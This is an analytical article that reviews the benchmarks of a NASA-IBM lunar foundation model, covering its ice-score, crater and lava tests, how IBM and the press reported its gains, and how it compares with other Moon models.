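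### How the test works

Fraccaro and colleagues cut the polar maps into patches 256 pixels wide, which is about 61 kilometres at 240 metres per pixel. The network receives all eight layers for a patch and returns a score between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The team used 108 patches for training and 25 for testing.

The two papers differ slightly on the rest. Fraccaro and colleagues used 23 patches for validation, while Patil and colleagues list 24. Patil and colleagues also give a total of 162 patches, although their three groups add up to 157. A square that reaches ten degrees from the pole on every side fits a nine-by-nine grid of whole patches, and two such grids make 162. The patches therefore probably don't overlap, but neither paper explains how the team chose the ones for testing.

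The ice test isn't good evidence that the model can learn from scarce labels. The training set had only 108 patches, but every pixel had a target score, so the networks had about seven million values to learn from, and the formula could produce more with little effort. In the lava test, by contrast, an expert had to draw each outline.

The papers report three measures:

- **MAE**, or mean absolute error, is the average distance between the network's score and the target.
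- **RMSE**, or root mean squared error, is the square root of the average squared distance. Squaring makes large errors count for more.
- **R²** is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared differences between each target and the average target. A perfect copy gets 1, and a network that gives every pixel the average score gets 0.

Suppose four pixels have targets of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a network returns 0.22, 0.37, 0.61 and 0.86. Its errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.06, so the MAE is 0.03. The squared errors add up to 0.005. Their average is 0.00125, and the square root of that gives an RMSE of about 0.035. The targets' squared differences from their average of 0.5 add up to 0.2, so

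R² = 1 − 0.005 ÷ 0.2 = 0.975.

A quarter of the pixels here account for almost three-quarters of the squared error, which is why RMSE is higher than MAE.

### The scores

Each network trained for 100 passes through the data. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Model | RMSE | Standard deviation of RMSE | MAE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar model, full fine-tuning | 0.0293 | 0.0013 | 0.0197 | 0.9884 |
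| Lunar model, LoRA | 0.0330 | 0.0005 | 0.0224 | 0.9853 |
| Lunar model, frozen encoder | 0.0357 | 0.0007 | 0.0246 | 0.9828 |
| SwinV2-B | 0.0377 | 0.0004 | 0.0256 | 0.9808 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.0439 | 0.0008 | 0.0298 | 0.9739 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.0442 | 0.0008 | 0.0301 | 0.9737 |
| DaViT-B | 0.0469 | 0.0007 | 0.0321 | 0.9704 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0788 | 0.0004 | 0.0568 | 0.9162 |
| ViT-B MAE | 0.0917 | 0.0009 | 0.0674 | 0.8865 |

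All three versions of the lunar model beat every ordinary model. The best version's lead over SwinV2-B is more than six times the larger of their standard deviations, which is too large to be explained by chance variation between training runs. Lunar pretraining doesn't explain the whole lead, because the model scored 0.0397 without any pretraining, helped by a design that takes in each layer separately.

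The differences are small in absolute terms. A network that gave every pixel the average score would have an RMSE of about 0.27, calculated from the published RMSE and R². SwinV2-B's RMSE is 86% lower than that, and the lunar model's is 89% lower. If the formula gives a place a score of 0.70, the lunar model is typically off by about 0.02 and SwinV2-B by about 0.026, so both would usually put the place in the same one of Coyan and colleagues' four levels.

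Patil and colleagues say they ran ResNet-50 and SwinV2-B on the same data to show that networks can learn the task, not to rank the models. Even ResNet-50 reaches an R² of 0.92, which is convincing evidence that networks can learn it.

### Where 22% and 23% come from

IBM Research says that the lunar model "reduced its error rate by 22%" compared with SwinV2-B. The figure matches the RMSE of the fully fine-tuned version:

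(0.0377 − 0.0293) ÷ 0.0377 ≈ 22.3%.

The subheading of IBM's press release has "up to 23%", and IBM doesn't explain the difference. The most likely source is the MAE of the same version:

(0.0256 − 0.0197) ÷ 0.0256 ≈ 23.0%.

Each percentage is correct for its measure. But a reader of the IBM Research article would probably credit LoRA with the result, because the article gives the 22% figure right after describing LoRA. The size of the lead depends on the version.

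| Lunar model | Lower RMSE than SwinV2-B | Lower MAE than SwinV2-B |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 22.3% | 23.0% |
| LoRA | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Frozen encoder | 5.3% | 3.9% |

A team that adopts LoRA to save memory should expect about half of the advertised gain on this task.

"Error rate" is also a misleading name for these measures, which are distances between two scores. The term usually means the share of answers that are wrong, so 22% suggests that the model makes fewer mistakes about which craters have ice. IBM Research describes the task as judging "from an unfamiliar image" whether a dark crater might contain ice, but the network gets eight calculated maps rather than a photograph, and one of them already gives the depth at which ice would survive.

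Some news outlets exaggerated the claim when they repeated it. The Next Web wrote that the model cut the error "in identifying potential ice deposits" by 23%, but didn't mention that the right answers came from the formula rather than from actual deposits. A Reuters story in the Malaysian newspaper The Star (2026), *IBM, NASA launch AI model to help map ice, craters on Moon*, said the model was up to 23% more accurate than common methods at finding important surface features. This applies a result about ice scores to surface features in general. It also treats a 23% smaller error as 23% more accuracy, although R² rose by less than one percentage point. Engadget gave the most useful detail when it explained that the comparison was with a map.

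### What it means to copy a formula

Anyone with the eight layers and the formula can calculate the target map exactly, with an RMSE of zero. The lunar model's RMSE is 0.0293, so it is a less accurate way to make this map.

The test also can't show whether the formula is right, because the scoring doesn't use any measurements of ice. If a drill found that a crater with a target of 0.9 was completely dry, a network that gave the crater 0.9 would still get a perfect score, and one that gave it 0.1 would still lose points. The same problem would arise if the drill found thick ice where the target is 0.1.

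Fraccaro and colleagues didn't test a much simpler model that predicts each pixel's score from the eight layer values at that pixel. A standard overlay combines the layers one cell at a time, without using neighbouring cells. If the target map was made that way, those eight values are enough to calculate each score, and a small model trained on millions of pixels might reproduce the map almost perfectly. The task is harder for an image network, because it groups pixels into patches and then has to recover the detail inside them.

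Judging by the sample maps, the scores seem to depend heavily on fine detail. Fraccaro and colleagues found that the lunar model kept the edges of shadowed regions sharp, whereas ConvNeXt-B smoothed them out. A network can draw sharp edges without having learned anything about ice, although they are useful on any map. A simple cell-by-cell program would help show how much of the lunar model's lead comes from sharper maps and how much from combining the layers better.

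The test is still defensible. Nobody has enough measurements of polar ice to train or score a network, so a test about ice has to use a substitute. A formula also gives one exact answer for every pixel, which avoids the misplaced outlines that affect the lava test.

The task is also realistic, because scientists who study the poles have to combine temperature, shadow and terrain. The lunar model's pretraining images included only two of the eight layers, slope and aspect, so the ice test measures how quickly the model can learn to use unfamiliar maps, which is a large part of a foundation model's purpose.

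### How many layers the model needs

Fraccaro and colleagues also trained networks on fewer layers. They started with slope and aspect, then added the others one at a time in the order of importance lunar scientists had assigned. They compared the lunar model with ConvNeXt-B and ran each combination three times. The table gives the average RMSE.

| Layers | Layer added | ConvNeXt-B | Lunar model |
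|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Slope and aspect only | 0.2083 | 0.1981 |
| 3 | Ice-stability depth | 0.0614 | 0.0434 |
| 4 | Maximum temperature | 0.0522 | 0.0412 |
| 5 | Permanent shadow | 0.0513 | 0.0393 |
| 6 | Density of permanent shadow | 0.0509 | 0.0403 |
| 7 | Distance to permanent shadow | 0.0517 | 0.0398 |
| 8 | Curvature | 0.0437 | 0.0288 |

With three layers, the lunar model does about as well as ConvNeXt-B does with all eight. Fraccaro and colleagues present this as a sign of what pretraining adds when inputs are scarce. SwinV2-B would have been a harder test, because it was the strongest ordinary model and scored 0.0377 with all eight layers in the main comparison. The lunar model doesn't beat that score with three layers or with seven, but only when curvature is added as the eighth.

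Most of the improvement comes from ice-stability depth. Adding this layer to slope and aspect reduces the lunar model's RMSE from 0.1981 to 0.0434, which is 91% of the total reduction between two layers and eight. For ConvNeXt-B, the share is 89%. The lunar model's R² would be roughly 0.47 with slope and aspect alone, and it rises to about 0.97 with ice-stability depth.

This makes sense because the depth layer alone is close to an answer. It comes from a heat-flow model that calculates where ice could survive and how deep it would have to be, and the network then has to convert those results into the formula's score. Its success with three layers is therefore better evidence that the formula depends strongly on ice-stability depth than that the network can find ice from very little information.

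The order in which the layers were added also matters. Maximum temperature and permanent shadow contain much of the same information as ice-stability depth, so whichever is added first will account for most of the effect. If the team had added maximum temperature first, it might have produced the big drop instead. Fraccaro and colleagues tried only one order, so their results don't show how much each layer would contribute alone.

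Adding temperature and the three shadow layers after that lowers the lunar model's RMSE only from 0.0434 to 0.0398, and two of the changes along the way are too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. Curvature, which the scientists ranked last, then lowers it to 0.0288, about three times the drop from the previous four layers combined. Perhaps curvature gives the network fine detail about hollows and ridges that the temperature and shadow layers mostly lack. It could also have a large weight in the formula. Someone who knew the weights could tell which explanation is right.

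The experiment measures how much each layer helps reproduce the expert's scores, so it doesn't show that curvature or ice-stability depth predicts real ice. If the expert had chosen different weights, the table would have been different.

A version that needs only three layers might save users some work, such as calculating permanent shadow. But most of the hard work would remain, because finding ice-stability depth takes a heat model, which requires data on how much sunlight reaches the ground.

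IBM Research's picture of the model's ice map lists four inputs: slope, aspect, ice-stability depth and maximum temperature. If the model used only those, its expected RMSE would be 0.0412. That would make the pictured version less accurate than the one that produced the 22% figure, and slightly less accurate than SwinV2-B with all eight layers.

### What could check the map

The formula doesn't use the most direct evidence for ice, so researchers could make a first check of it against those existing observations. They could compare pairs of places that are equally cold but have different scores, and see whether infrared signs of frost are more common where the score is higher. They could also compare the scores with the hydrogen map over large areas. Both checks would be weak, because infrared observations cover only the surface and the hydrogen map is so coarse.

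A real test would require drilling into the soil. In March 2025, the Houston company Intuitive Machines landed its second Moon lander near Mons Mouton, carrying a NASA experiment called PRIME-1 that combined a drill with an instrument for identifying gases. The lander came to rest on its side, and NASA's engineers could extend the drill and show that it moved but couldn't take a soil sample. Hancock, Vendiola and colleagues (2026) plotted the intended and actual landing sites over a map of ice-stability depth. If the drill had reached the soil, scientists could have compared the result directly with the layer that dominates the formula.

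Coyan and colleagues designed their map for the Volatiles Investigating Polar Exploration Rover (VIPER). The rover carries instruments for detecting hydrogen, water and other gases, and a drill that reaches one metre down, the depth the map covers. NASA expects the rover to show in detail where the water is and how much of it people could use.

NASA cancelled the VIPER rover mission in July 2024 because of delays and rising costs, although engineers had already assembled the rover. In September 2025 it revived the mission by choosing Blue Origin to deliver the rover on a Blue Moon Mark 1 lander, with a target of late 2027. NASA (2024), a guide for scientists who wanted to join the team, lists Astrobotic's Griffin as the lander, but that plan is out of date.

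The planned route is well suited to testing the formula. According to NASA's guide, the rover is due to visit a range of "ice stability regions", which differ in how deep ice would have to lie to survive. It can therefore drill in places where the heat model predicts shallow ice, deeper ice or no ice. If the rover finds as much water in low-scoring ground as in high-scoring ground, the experts will have to change the weights or drop some of the layers. A completely dry site would be harder to interpret, because the formula might still rank places correctly in parts of the Moon where more water had arrived.

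The rover's main work area is small, however. *The Relevance of the VIPER Mission to NASA's Artemis Human Exploration* (Heldmann, Colaprete and colleagues, 2026) shows it as about five by four kilometres, which is roughly 350 pixels of the map in the ice test, or about 0.5% of a single patch. The area is also on high ground with long periods of sunlight, which the rover needs for power. Success there would be encouraging but wouldn't prove that the formula works in a large, deep crater that has been dark for billions of years.

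If VIPER's data change the formula, researchers can run the new version on the eight layers to get a new map, but they would have to fine-tune the lunar model again. It might be more useful to fine-tune it on the rover's measurements and add the hydrogen and radar maps that the formula ignores, since the model could then learn relationships that no expert had written down. With measurements from only one small area, though, the model could easily learn patterns that hold only at Mons Mouton, and researchers would need drill results from somewhere else to check whether it had.

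## How much of the gain comes from training on Moon data?

Pretraining on lunar maps improved the model's average score in all four tests. But on lava patches, models pretrained on photographs got nearly all of the same benefit, and on ice, the model's design explains part of its lead. The 100-metre crater test is the clearest evidence that Moon data in particular helped, though even there Fraccaro and colleagues didn't train the competing models in the same way.

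### Why beating a photograph model isn't enough

The lunar model scored 6.7% higher than SwinV2-B on 100-metre craters, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on two million lunar tiles. The two networks also differ in design, in patch size (eight pixels for the lunar model, four for SwinV2-B) and in how the team fine-tuned them. Any of these differences could have produced the lead or reduced it.

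*CETUS* (2026), a study of how well pretrained models work on radar images of Saturn's moon Titan, has a similar problem. Some of the networks it compares had different training settings, so it treats the results as comparisons of whole training set-ups, and the lunar scores should be read the same way.

The random-initialisation control, a copy of the lunar model with no pretraining, reduces the uncertainty. The table compares this control with the best pretrained version.

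| Test | Measure | Untrained copy | Best pretrained version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m craters | mAP | 0.2289 | 0.2581 (LoRA) | 12.8% higher |
| 1 m craters | mAP | 0.1274 | 0.1543 (LoRA) | 21.1% higher |
| Lava patches | IoU | 0.3142 | 0.5709 (frozen encoder) | 81.7% higher |
| Ice | RMSE (lower is better) | 0.0397 | 0.0293 (full fine-tuning) | 26.2% lower |

Choosing the best of three versions slightly overstates the benefit of pretraining. Full fine-tuning is a closer comparison because it adjusts every weight, as training the untrained copy does. With full fine-tuning, the gain falls to 10.8% for 100-metre craters and 14.6% for one-metre craters. The gain on one-metre craters is then smaller than the variation between runs of the pretrained model, so the evidence for it comes mainly from LoRA.

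Pretraining also helped more when there were fewer labels, as one would expect if it partly substitutes for them. With half the training tiles in the 100-metre test, the fully fine-tuned model beat the untrained copy by 15.7%.

### Moon maps or just any pretraining?

Comparing the model with an untrained copy measures the effect of pretraining, but not how much of that effect comes from using Moon data, because the team didn't pretrain the same network on other data.

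ResNet-50 gives a rough idea of how much of the gain comes from Moon data, because Fraccaro and colleagues ran it with and without pretraining on photographs. The table shows how much each kind of pretraining improved the score, with the lunar model fully fine-tuned.

| Test | Photographs (ResNet-50) | Moon maps (lunar model) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m craters | 3.4% better | 10.8% better |
| 1 m craters | 8.9% better | 14.6% better |
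| Lava patches | 35.3% better | 81.2% better |
| Ice | 13.4% worse | 26.2% better |

The model pretrained on Moon maps does better each time, but ResNet-50 is an old and much smaller network. ViT-B MAE is a closer match because it is a transformer of the same size as the lunar encoder. Its developers also pretrained it by hiding patches of images, but they used photographs.

On lava patches, ViT-B MAE, which was pretrained on photographs, scored 0.5541, giving it about 93% of the lunar model's advantage over the untrained copy. ConvNeXtV2-B, also pretrained on photographs, has 99%. Fraccaro and colleagues conclude that pretraining is essential for this test, which seems right with only 100 training images, but there is little evidence that the pretraining has to use Moon data.

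The results differed on the 100-metre crater test, where ViT-B MAE scored 0.2259, no better than the untrained copy's 0.2289, while the fully fine-tuned lunar model reached 0.2537. These scores suggest that pretraining on Moon maps helped a lot with craters. They are weaker evidence that pretraining on photographs didn't help, because the models also differ in patch size. The standard ViT-B MAE uses patches 16 pixels wide, about as wide as a typical crater in the test, and the untrained copy's smaller patches may have made up for its lack of pretraining.

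The comparison with SwinV2-B is more convincing because the untrained copy did worse than four of the six photograph models, including SwinV2-B. The design alone therefore can't explain why the pretrained version beat them all.

### Why the design matters for ice

On the ice task, the untrained copy has an error of 0.0397, which is lower than that of every model trained on photographs except SwinV2-B (0.0377). ViT-B MAE's error, 0.0917, is more than twice the untrained copy's.

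Fraccaro and colleagues attribute this to the lunar model's separate input layer for each map, which lets the encoder compare temperature in one place with shadow in another. The models pretrained on photographs receive the maps stacked as nine channels (aspect needs two), which their first layer blends together.

That first layer had learned to combine red, green and blue, which may be a poor starting point for combining temperature and curvature. This might explain why ResNet-50 did worse on the ice task with pretraining on photographs than without it.

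How much credit the design deserves depends on the rival:

- **ViT-B MAE.** The untrained copy already has 83% of the best lunar version's lead over it.
- **ConvNeXt-B.** The untrained copy has 30% of the lead.
- **SwinV2-B.** The untrained copy is slightly behind, so the lunar model needed pretraining to get ahead at all.

Patil and colleagues report the same ice scores for ResNet-50 and SwinV2-B but say that a "multimodal fusion decoder" combined the networks' outputs, which suggests that each map went through the network separately. If so, stacking can't explain why those two models did worse. The released fine-tuning code should show which description is right.

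The experiment with fewer maps didn't include the untrained copy, so the lunar model's advantage over ConvNeXt-B could come from the separate input layers rather than from pretraining.

### Full fine-tuning, LoRA or a frozen encoder?

No single way of adapting the model was best everywhere. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over five runs.

| Test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Frozen encoder |
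|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m craters, mAP | 0.2537 ± 0.0034 | 0.2581 ± 0.0017 | 0.1871 ± 0.0024 |
| 1 m craters, mAP | 0.1460 ± 0.0264 | 0.1543 ± 0.0098 | 0.1295 ± 0.0038 |
| Lava patches, IoU | 0.5693 ± 0.0114 | 0.5593 ± 0.0137 | 0.5709 ± 0.0114 |
| Ice, RMSE (lower is better) | 0.0293 ± 0.0013 | 0.0330 ± 0.0005 | 0.0357 ± 0.0007 |

LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, has the highest average in both crater tests. Full fine-tuning is clearly best on ice, perhaps because six of the eight maps were new to the encoder as images, so more of the encoder had to change. The frozen encoder scores highest on lava patches, but its lead is far too small to matter.

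On 100-metre craters, the frozen encoder scored well below the untrained copy's 0.2289, so with 800 labelled tiles, starting from scratch worked better than using the pretrained encoder unchanged. The frozen version's main weakness was drawing precise boxes. It scored 26% lower than LoRA when a box had to match a crater only loosely (AP@50), and 42% lower when the match had to be closer (AP@75).

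The pretraining task may be partly responsible. The model learned to predict one code for each 16-pixel patch, which often doesn't require the exact position where a crater's rim crosses the patch. Outlining a lava patch depends less on such precision, because a small error at the edge barely lowers a score based on shared area. Fraccaro and colleagues suggest that training fewer weights also helps the frozen encoder do well on lava patches, by making it harder to memorise 100 images.

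#### Where the paper's text and tables disagree

Some of the paper's statements about these results don't match its tables:

- The abstract claims that LoRA matches or beats full fine-tuning on lava patches and varies less between runs. Its average there is slightly lower and its variation slightly larger. "Matches" is fair, since the difference is small, but "varies less" is wrong for this test.
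- The conclusion puts the frozen encoder below every baseline on craters. That is true at 100 metres per pixel, but in the one-metre test the frozen encoder beat ViT-B MAE.
- The conclusion also has the untrained copy beating five of seven ImageNet models on ice. The table has only six such models, and the copy beat five of them. The abstract gets this right.

The conclusion also gives two incompatible explanations for the lava results. It attributes full fine-tuning's advantage to greater freedom to adapt, but attributes the frozen encoder's even higher score to having less freedom. The scores are so close that neither explanation is needed.

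Fraccaro and colleagues advise users to start with LoRA, use full fine-tuning for small datasets, and test a frozen encoder before relying on it. Starting with LoRA makes sense, but the evidence for full fine-tuning on small datasets is weak. Full fine-tuning only tied on lava patches, and the ice test has about seven million target values even though it has few map patches.

The warning about frozen encoders is sensible, but retraining can also hurt performance. In *CETUS*, retraining the last two layers of DINOv2, a general image model, raised its score by about four percentage points compared with training a simple classifier on the frozen model's output. The same retraining lowered the score of DOFA, an Earth-observation model, by about 20 points.

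### Was the comparison fair?

The gain can't be attributed entirely to training on Moon data. Fraccaro and colleagues write that only the encoder's weights and starting point differ between models in the same test, but later explain that they deliberately used different training recipes. The main difference is the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step.

| Test | Pretrained lunar model | Photograph models and untrained copy |
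|---|---|---|
| Craters | 0.00005, with each layer learning at 65% of the rate of the one above | 0.0001 throughout |
| Lava patches | 0.0001 for the encoder and 0.0003 for the head, with each encoder layer at 85% of the rate of the one above | 0.0001 throughout |
| Ice | 0.0003, with each encoder layer at 85% of the rate of the one above | 0.0003 throughout |

The researchers say that slower learning in the lower layers protects what the model learned in pretraining, and that the untrained copy has no pretraining to protect. For the photograph models, they used settings common in the literature for each design.

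The argument about the untrained copy is sound, but the photograph models also have pretraining to protect, and only the lunar model got the gentler training settings. On ice, the photograph models were trained at three times the learning rate used in the other tests, with no protection for their lower layers. The effect on their scores is unknown, but the lunar model's leads might have been smaller if every model had used its best settings.

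Paolo Fraccaro, one of the lunar model's researchers, also helped write *Fine-tune Smarter, Not Harder* (Marti Escofet, Blumenstiel and colleagues, 2025), a study of Earth-observation models that used a fairer method. For each combination of model, dataset and fine-tuning method, the team ran 16 trials to find a good learning rate, then trained five times with the best one. Fraccaro and colleagues report no such search for the lunar tests. A search of that size would have taken 176 extra training runs for the 11 entries in the ice table alone.

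Tuning can change which model performs best. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained simple networks on the target task alone in satellite imaging, genomics and time series. When tuned well, these networks matched or beat the latest foundation models in all three fields.

The untrained copy may also have been at a disadvantage because it had little time to train. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018) found that networks starting from random weights can catch up with pretrained ones if they train for about as long as pretraining and fine-tuning take together. In the lunar crater tests, every network, including the untrained copy, trained for at most 100 passes through the data. The measured gains may therefore overstate the benefit of pretraining for someone who can train for longer.

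### The comparison that is missing

None of the models pretrained on photographs had further pretraining on lunar images. If SwinV2-B had trained on the SomBench tiles before fine-tuning and then matched the lunar model, the data would account for most of the gain. A team could also run the reverse test by starting from the weights of TerraMind, an Earth model with nearly the same design as the lunar model. TerraMind would need new input layers for the lunar maps, but Fraccaro and colleagues already added such layers for the ice test.

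*Do Satellite Tasks Need Special Pretraining?* (2025) made this kind of comparison for Earth, between an existing iBOT network pretrained on ImageNet and a new one pretrained on a satellite collection of similar size. Pretraining on satellite images brought no consistent benefit.

Marti Escofet and colleagues found that, with full fine-tuning, a transformer trained on photographs averaged 67.1% across five Earth-mapping tests, compared with 66.6% for Clay, a model of about the same size trained on Earth data.

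Training on lunar data may add more than training on satellite images of Earth. Those images show roads, fields and buildings, which are also common in photographs, but craters under a low Sun are not. These Earth results are a good reason to test whether lunar data adds more instead of assuming it.

In *Moonstone*, Prasad and Mazumder (2026) compared their own lunar model with a plainer network pretrained on the same lunar data. In a test of identifying geologic units, the plainer network got 44.8% right, compared with 40.1% for an untrained network and 52.4% for their own design with a frozen encoder. This suggests that both the Moon data and the design helped.

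The model trained on photographs scored only 33.2%, but its weights were frozen. Freezing the NASA-IBM encoder also lowered its score below that of its untrained copy on 100-metre craters, so a low score from a frozen network is weak evidence of how useful photographs are for training.

### Experiments still to run

Fraccaro and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated the effects of their two main changes to TerraMind's method. They would have to pretrain the model again without the Sun and camera angles to measure the effect of the lighting inputs, and pretrain one model on WAC tiles alone and another on NAC tiles alone to find out whether training at both scales helps.

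In the lava test, the network received only a single-channel photograph, so the lighting inputs could have helped only through what the encoder learned in pretraining.

Three extra runs at 1,100 GPU-hours each would take only about nine days on the same 16 processors. The comparison of scales also has a precedent. *MOMO* (2026), a study of a model for Mars, trained a separate model on data from each of three sensors, as well as one on all the data together.

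Patil and colleagues recommend using the recorded Sun angles to check whether a model has learned the lighting instead of the geology. Neither paper breaks down its scores by Sun angle, but anyone with the released weights and test images could do so without further training.

### Does it cost less to fine-tune?

IBM claims that its model has lower fine-tuning costs than SwinV2-B for both lava patches and metre-scale craters, but gives no figure to support this. Fraccaro and colleagues published no fine-tuning times, memory use or costs for any model.

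The closest available figure is from IBM Research, which says LoRA left 90% of the weights frozen. The added matrices hold roughly two to three million weights, or about 3% of the encoder, so the task head probably accounts for most of the remaining 10%. *Low-Rank Adaptation of Geospatial Foundation Models for Wildfire Mapping Using Sentinel-2 Data* (2026) reports a similar gap for TerraMind, where LoRA with smaller matrices trained 0.5% of the encoder but 15% of the whole network, including the decoder.

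Full fine-tuning typically stores three extra numbers for every weight it adjusts, or about one gigabyte for an encoder with 86 million weights. LoRA avoids nearly all of that, but the saving is small on a processor like the H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. Marti Escofet and colleagues found that LoRA and similar methods also shortened training for Earth models. But those savings are relative to full fine-tuning of the same model, whereas IBM's comparison is with SwinV2-B.

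The lunar model could need more computing per image than SwinV2-B. In the ice test, it cuts each of eight maps into 1,024 patches and processes all 8,192 together, so each encoder layer compares about 67 million pairs. SwinV2-B receives the maps as one stacked image and compares patches only within small windows. The difference should be smaller for craters and lava patches, because the models use far fewer maps for those tasks. To support its claim, IBM would need to publish the time and memory each model took to fine-tune on the same hardware.

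## How does it compare with other AI models of the Moon?

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have tested the NASA-IBM model against another lunar model, so their accuracy can't be ranked. But the models suit different jobs. *LunarFM* (Girona-Mata, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for comparing regions and looking for minerals. Prasad and Mazumder's Moonstone also works at regional scale. *The Moon's Many Faces* (Sander, Tenthoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that works out the shape of the ground from sharp photographs. Of these, only the NASA-IBM model covers both regional and metre scales.

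| | LunarFM | Moonstone | Sander and colleagues' model | NASA-IBM model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground per pixel | About 135 m | About 237 m | 0.5 m | 100 m and 1 m |
| Coverage | 70°S to 70°N | Whole Moon, with gaps in some maps | Six Apollo sites | Most of the Moon at 100 m, under 1% at 1 m |
| Publicly released | Data, weights, code and embeddings | Data, weights and code | No release mentioned | Data, weights and code |
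| Published tests | Minerals, geologic units | Craters, lava plains, geology, age, composition, temperature | Terrain, surface brightness | Craters, lava patches, ice scores |

### LunarFM

LunarFM comes from LunarLab, a partnership between Luxembourg's space agency, the European Space Resources Innovation Centre and the company Trillium Technologies. It uses 18 channels (single layers of data) from three missions. Seven are colours from the Wide Angle Camera, and the rest cover elevation, temperature, rocks, radar, gravity and brightness.

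Girona-Mata and colleagues cut the maps into 201,600 tiles, each half a degree across, or about 15 kilometres from north to south. During pretraining they hid 85% of the patches and had the network rebuild the missing pixel values, whereas the NASA-IBM model predicts codes. They then used the network to summarise each tile as an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. A tile holds 225,792 values (18 × 112 × 112), so its embedding is about 300 times smaller.

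Users can download the embeddings and work with them on an ordinary computer without running LunarFM. For example, they can find places similar to a known site by searching for tiles with similar embeddings. Girona-Mata and colleagues show examples of such searches but don't score the results.

To test a search for titanium, the researchers trained a simple prediction program on ten tiles, five from areas that geologists had marked as rich in titanium and five from areas with very little. Over 20 repeats, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.784 with an existing titanium map, where 1 would be a perfect match. Picking the ten tiles at random instead lowered the average to 0.653 and made the results vary about ten times as much.

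The test has the same weakness as NASA and IBM's ice test. Scientists calculated the titanium map from the Wide Angle Camera's ultraviolet and visible images, and LunarFM takes those colours as input, so it may largely have recovered a known calculation. Girona-Mata and colleagues didn't try the same ten tiles with the original colours in place of the embeddings, a comparison that would have shown how much LunarFM added.

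In their geology test, the program had to identify which of 49 types of ground on a US Geological Survey map covers most of each tile. It was right for 33.6% of tiles when the test tiles came from diagonal bands spread across the Moon. Accuracy fell to 19.8% when they instead held back the easternmost fifth of longitudes for testing, and to 14.6% when they held back the northernmost fifth of latitudes. Some types of ground occur mainly in one region, so a program that has never trained there has little chance of recognising them.

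The publicity for LunarFM goes well beyond these results. The model has no data beyond 70 degrees latitude, and Girona-Mata and colleagues warn that it may be too coarse for assessing landing sites. Yet FDL Lunarlab's *A Lunar Foundation Model* (2025) lists finding polar ice and choosing landing sites among the model's uses, and suggests asking a chat interface where to land near the south pole to search for ice.

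### Moonstone

Prasad and Mazumder work at the Finnish Meteorological Institute and the German Climate Computing Centre. Their model takes 28 channels from five missions, including eight infrared bands from India's Chandrayaan-1 that help identify minerals.

Prasad and Mazumder sorted the channels into seven groups, such as gravity, radar and temperature, and gave each group its own input layer. The infrared bands share a layer because their combined pattern identifies a mineral. In about half of the training steps, one or two groups were left fully visible and 90% of the others was hidden, so the network had to infer, say, temperature from terrain. Gaps in the data were a bigger problem than for the NASA-IBM model's image inputs, since radar covers less than a fifth of the Moon. Prasad and Mazumder therefore made the network ignore a missing group instead of reading it as zeros. Without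 that step, accuracy on geology fell by 4.6 percentage points.

Researchers tested the NASA-IBM Lunar Foundation Model on six tasks. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) usually refers to the overlap score from the lava patch test, averaged over the feature and its background.

| Task | Measure | No pretraining | Moonstone, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craters over 10 km wide | mIoU | 0.621 | 0.768 |
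| Lava plains or highlands | mIoU | 0.901 | 0.936 |
| Geologic unit (49 types) | Accuracy | 40.1% | 56.3% |
| Surface age (5 periods) | Accuracy | 58.7% | 73.2% |
| Iron and titanium | R² | 0.802 | 0.908 |
| Temperature and related maps, from the other groups | R² | 0.941 | 0.987 |

The crater result is the most useful of these because Prasad and Mazumder also trained a network modelled on DeepMoon, an earlier specialised crater finder. Moonstone beat that network, which scored 0.712.

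The iron and titanium result means much less because the maps that supply the right answers are also two of the 28 input channels, so the network can copy them.

It is also hard to tell how much pretraining helped. Prasad and Mazumder describe the network with no pretraining as a copy of their encoder with random weights in the main text, but as a much smaller network with three convolutional layers in the supplement. If the supplement is right, some of the gain in the table comes from using a larger network. Pretraining also used random squares from the whole Moon, including the test areas, although without the labels.

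Moonstone still performed fairly well at latitudes outside its fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on labels from within 60 degrees of the equator, it scored 0.732 for craters between 70 and 80 degrees latitude, compared with 0.768 in the ordinary test.

Prasad and Mazumder also tested TerraMind, the Earth model whose design NASA and IBM adapted. Fine-tuned from its Earth weights, it identified 41.6% of geologic units correctly, barely better than the network with no pretraining. This supports NASA and IBM's decision to train new weights, but only weakly, because Prasad and Mazumder had to fit 28 lunar channels into an input layer meant for Earth data.

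### Sander and colleagues' terrain model

Sander and colleagues at TU Dortmund University in Germany started with six Narrow Angle Camera images of Apollo landing sites. They used shape from shading, which works out how the ground tilts from how brightly it reflects sunlight, to make three more maps of each site. These show elevation, the direction the surface faces, and albedo (how reflective the material itself is).

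They then trained a transformer to predict any of the four maps from the others. Like the NASA-IBM model, it turns patches into codes and predicts the hidden ones. The training set has 1.7 million small images, but they come from only five photographs. Neighbouring images are offset by a seventh of their width, so the same spot can appear in 49 of them. Together, the images cover roughly 440 square kilometres.

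The researchers tested the model on the Apollo 11 site, which they had kept out of training. Given only a photograph of the site, the model produced terrain with a structural similarity of 76.9%. This measure compares the patterns in two images, and identical images score 100%. Here, the images showed the predicted and calculated terrain under the same artificial light. Sander and colleagues cite scores of 60.8% and 93% for two earlier terrain models, but those models were tested on different data.

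Like the NASA-IBM model, their model often gets the shape right but the height wrong. Even when it had the other three maps, its elevations had a typical error of 61 metres on terrain that spanned 356 metres. A lander team would need an independent height measurement to correct that. All six photographs were taken with the Sun between 41 and 49 degrees from overhead, so the results are limited evidence of how the model would perform in polar lighting.

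The group has since used a similar model to study lunar swirls, bright markings whose origin is disputed. In *Investigating Lunar Swirls Using a Multimodal Transformer*, Sander, Wohlfarth and colleagues (2026) trained it on 12 kinds of data from eight swirls, then removed inputs one at a time to see which predictions got worse. Brightness depended more on mineral content inside the swirls than outside, while temperature and radar showed no similar change. The researchers take this as evidence that the ground in swirls weathers more slowly, though they say orbital data alone can't identify the cause.

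### Which model suits which job

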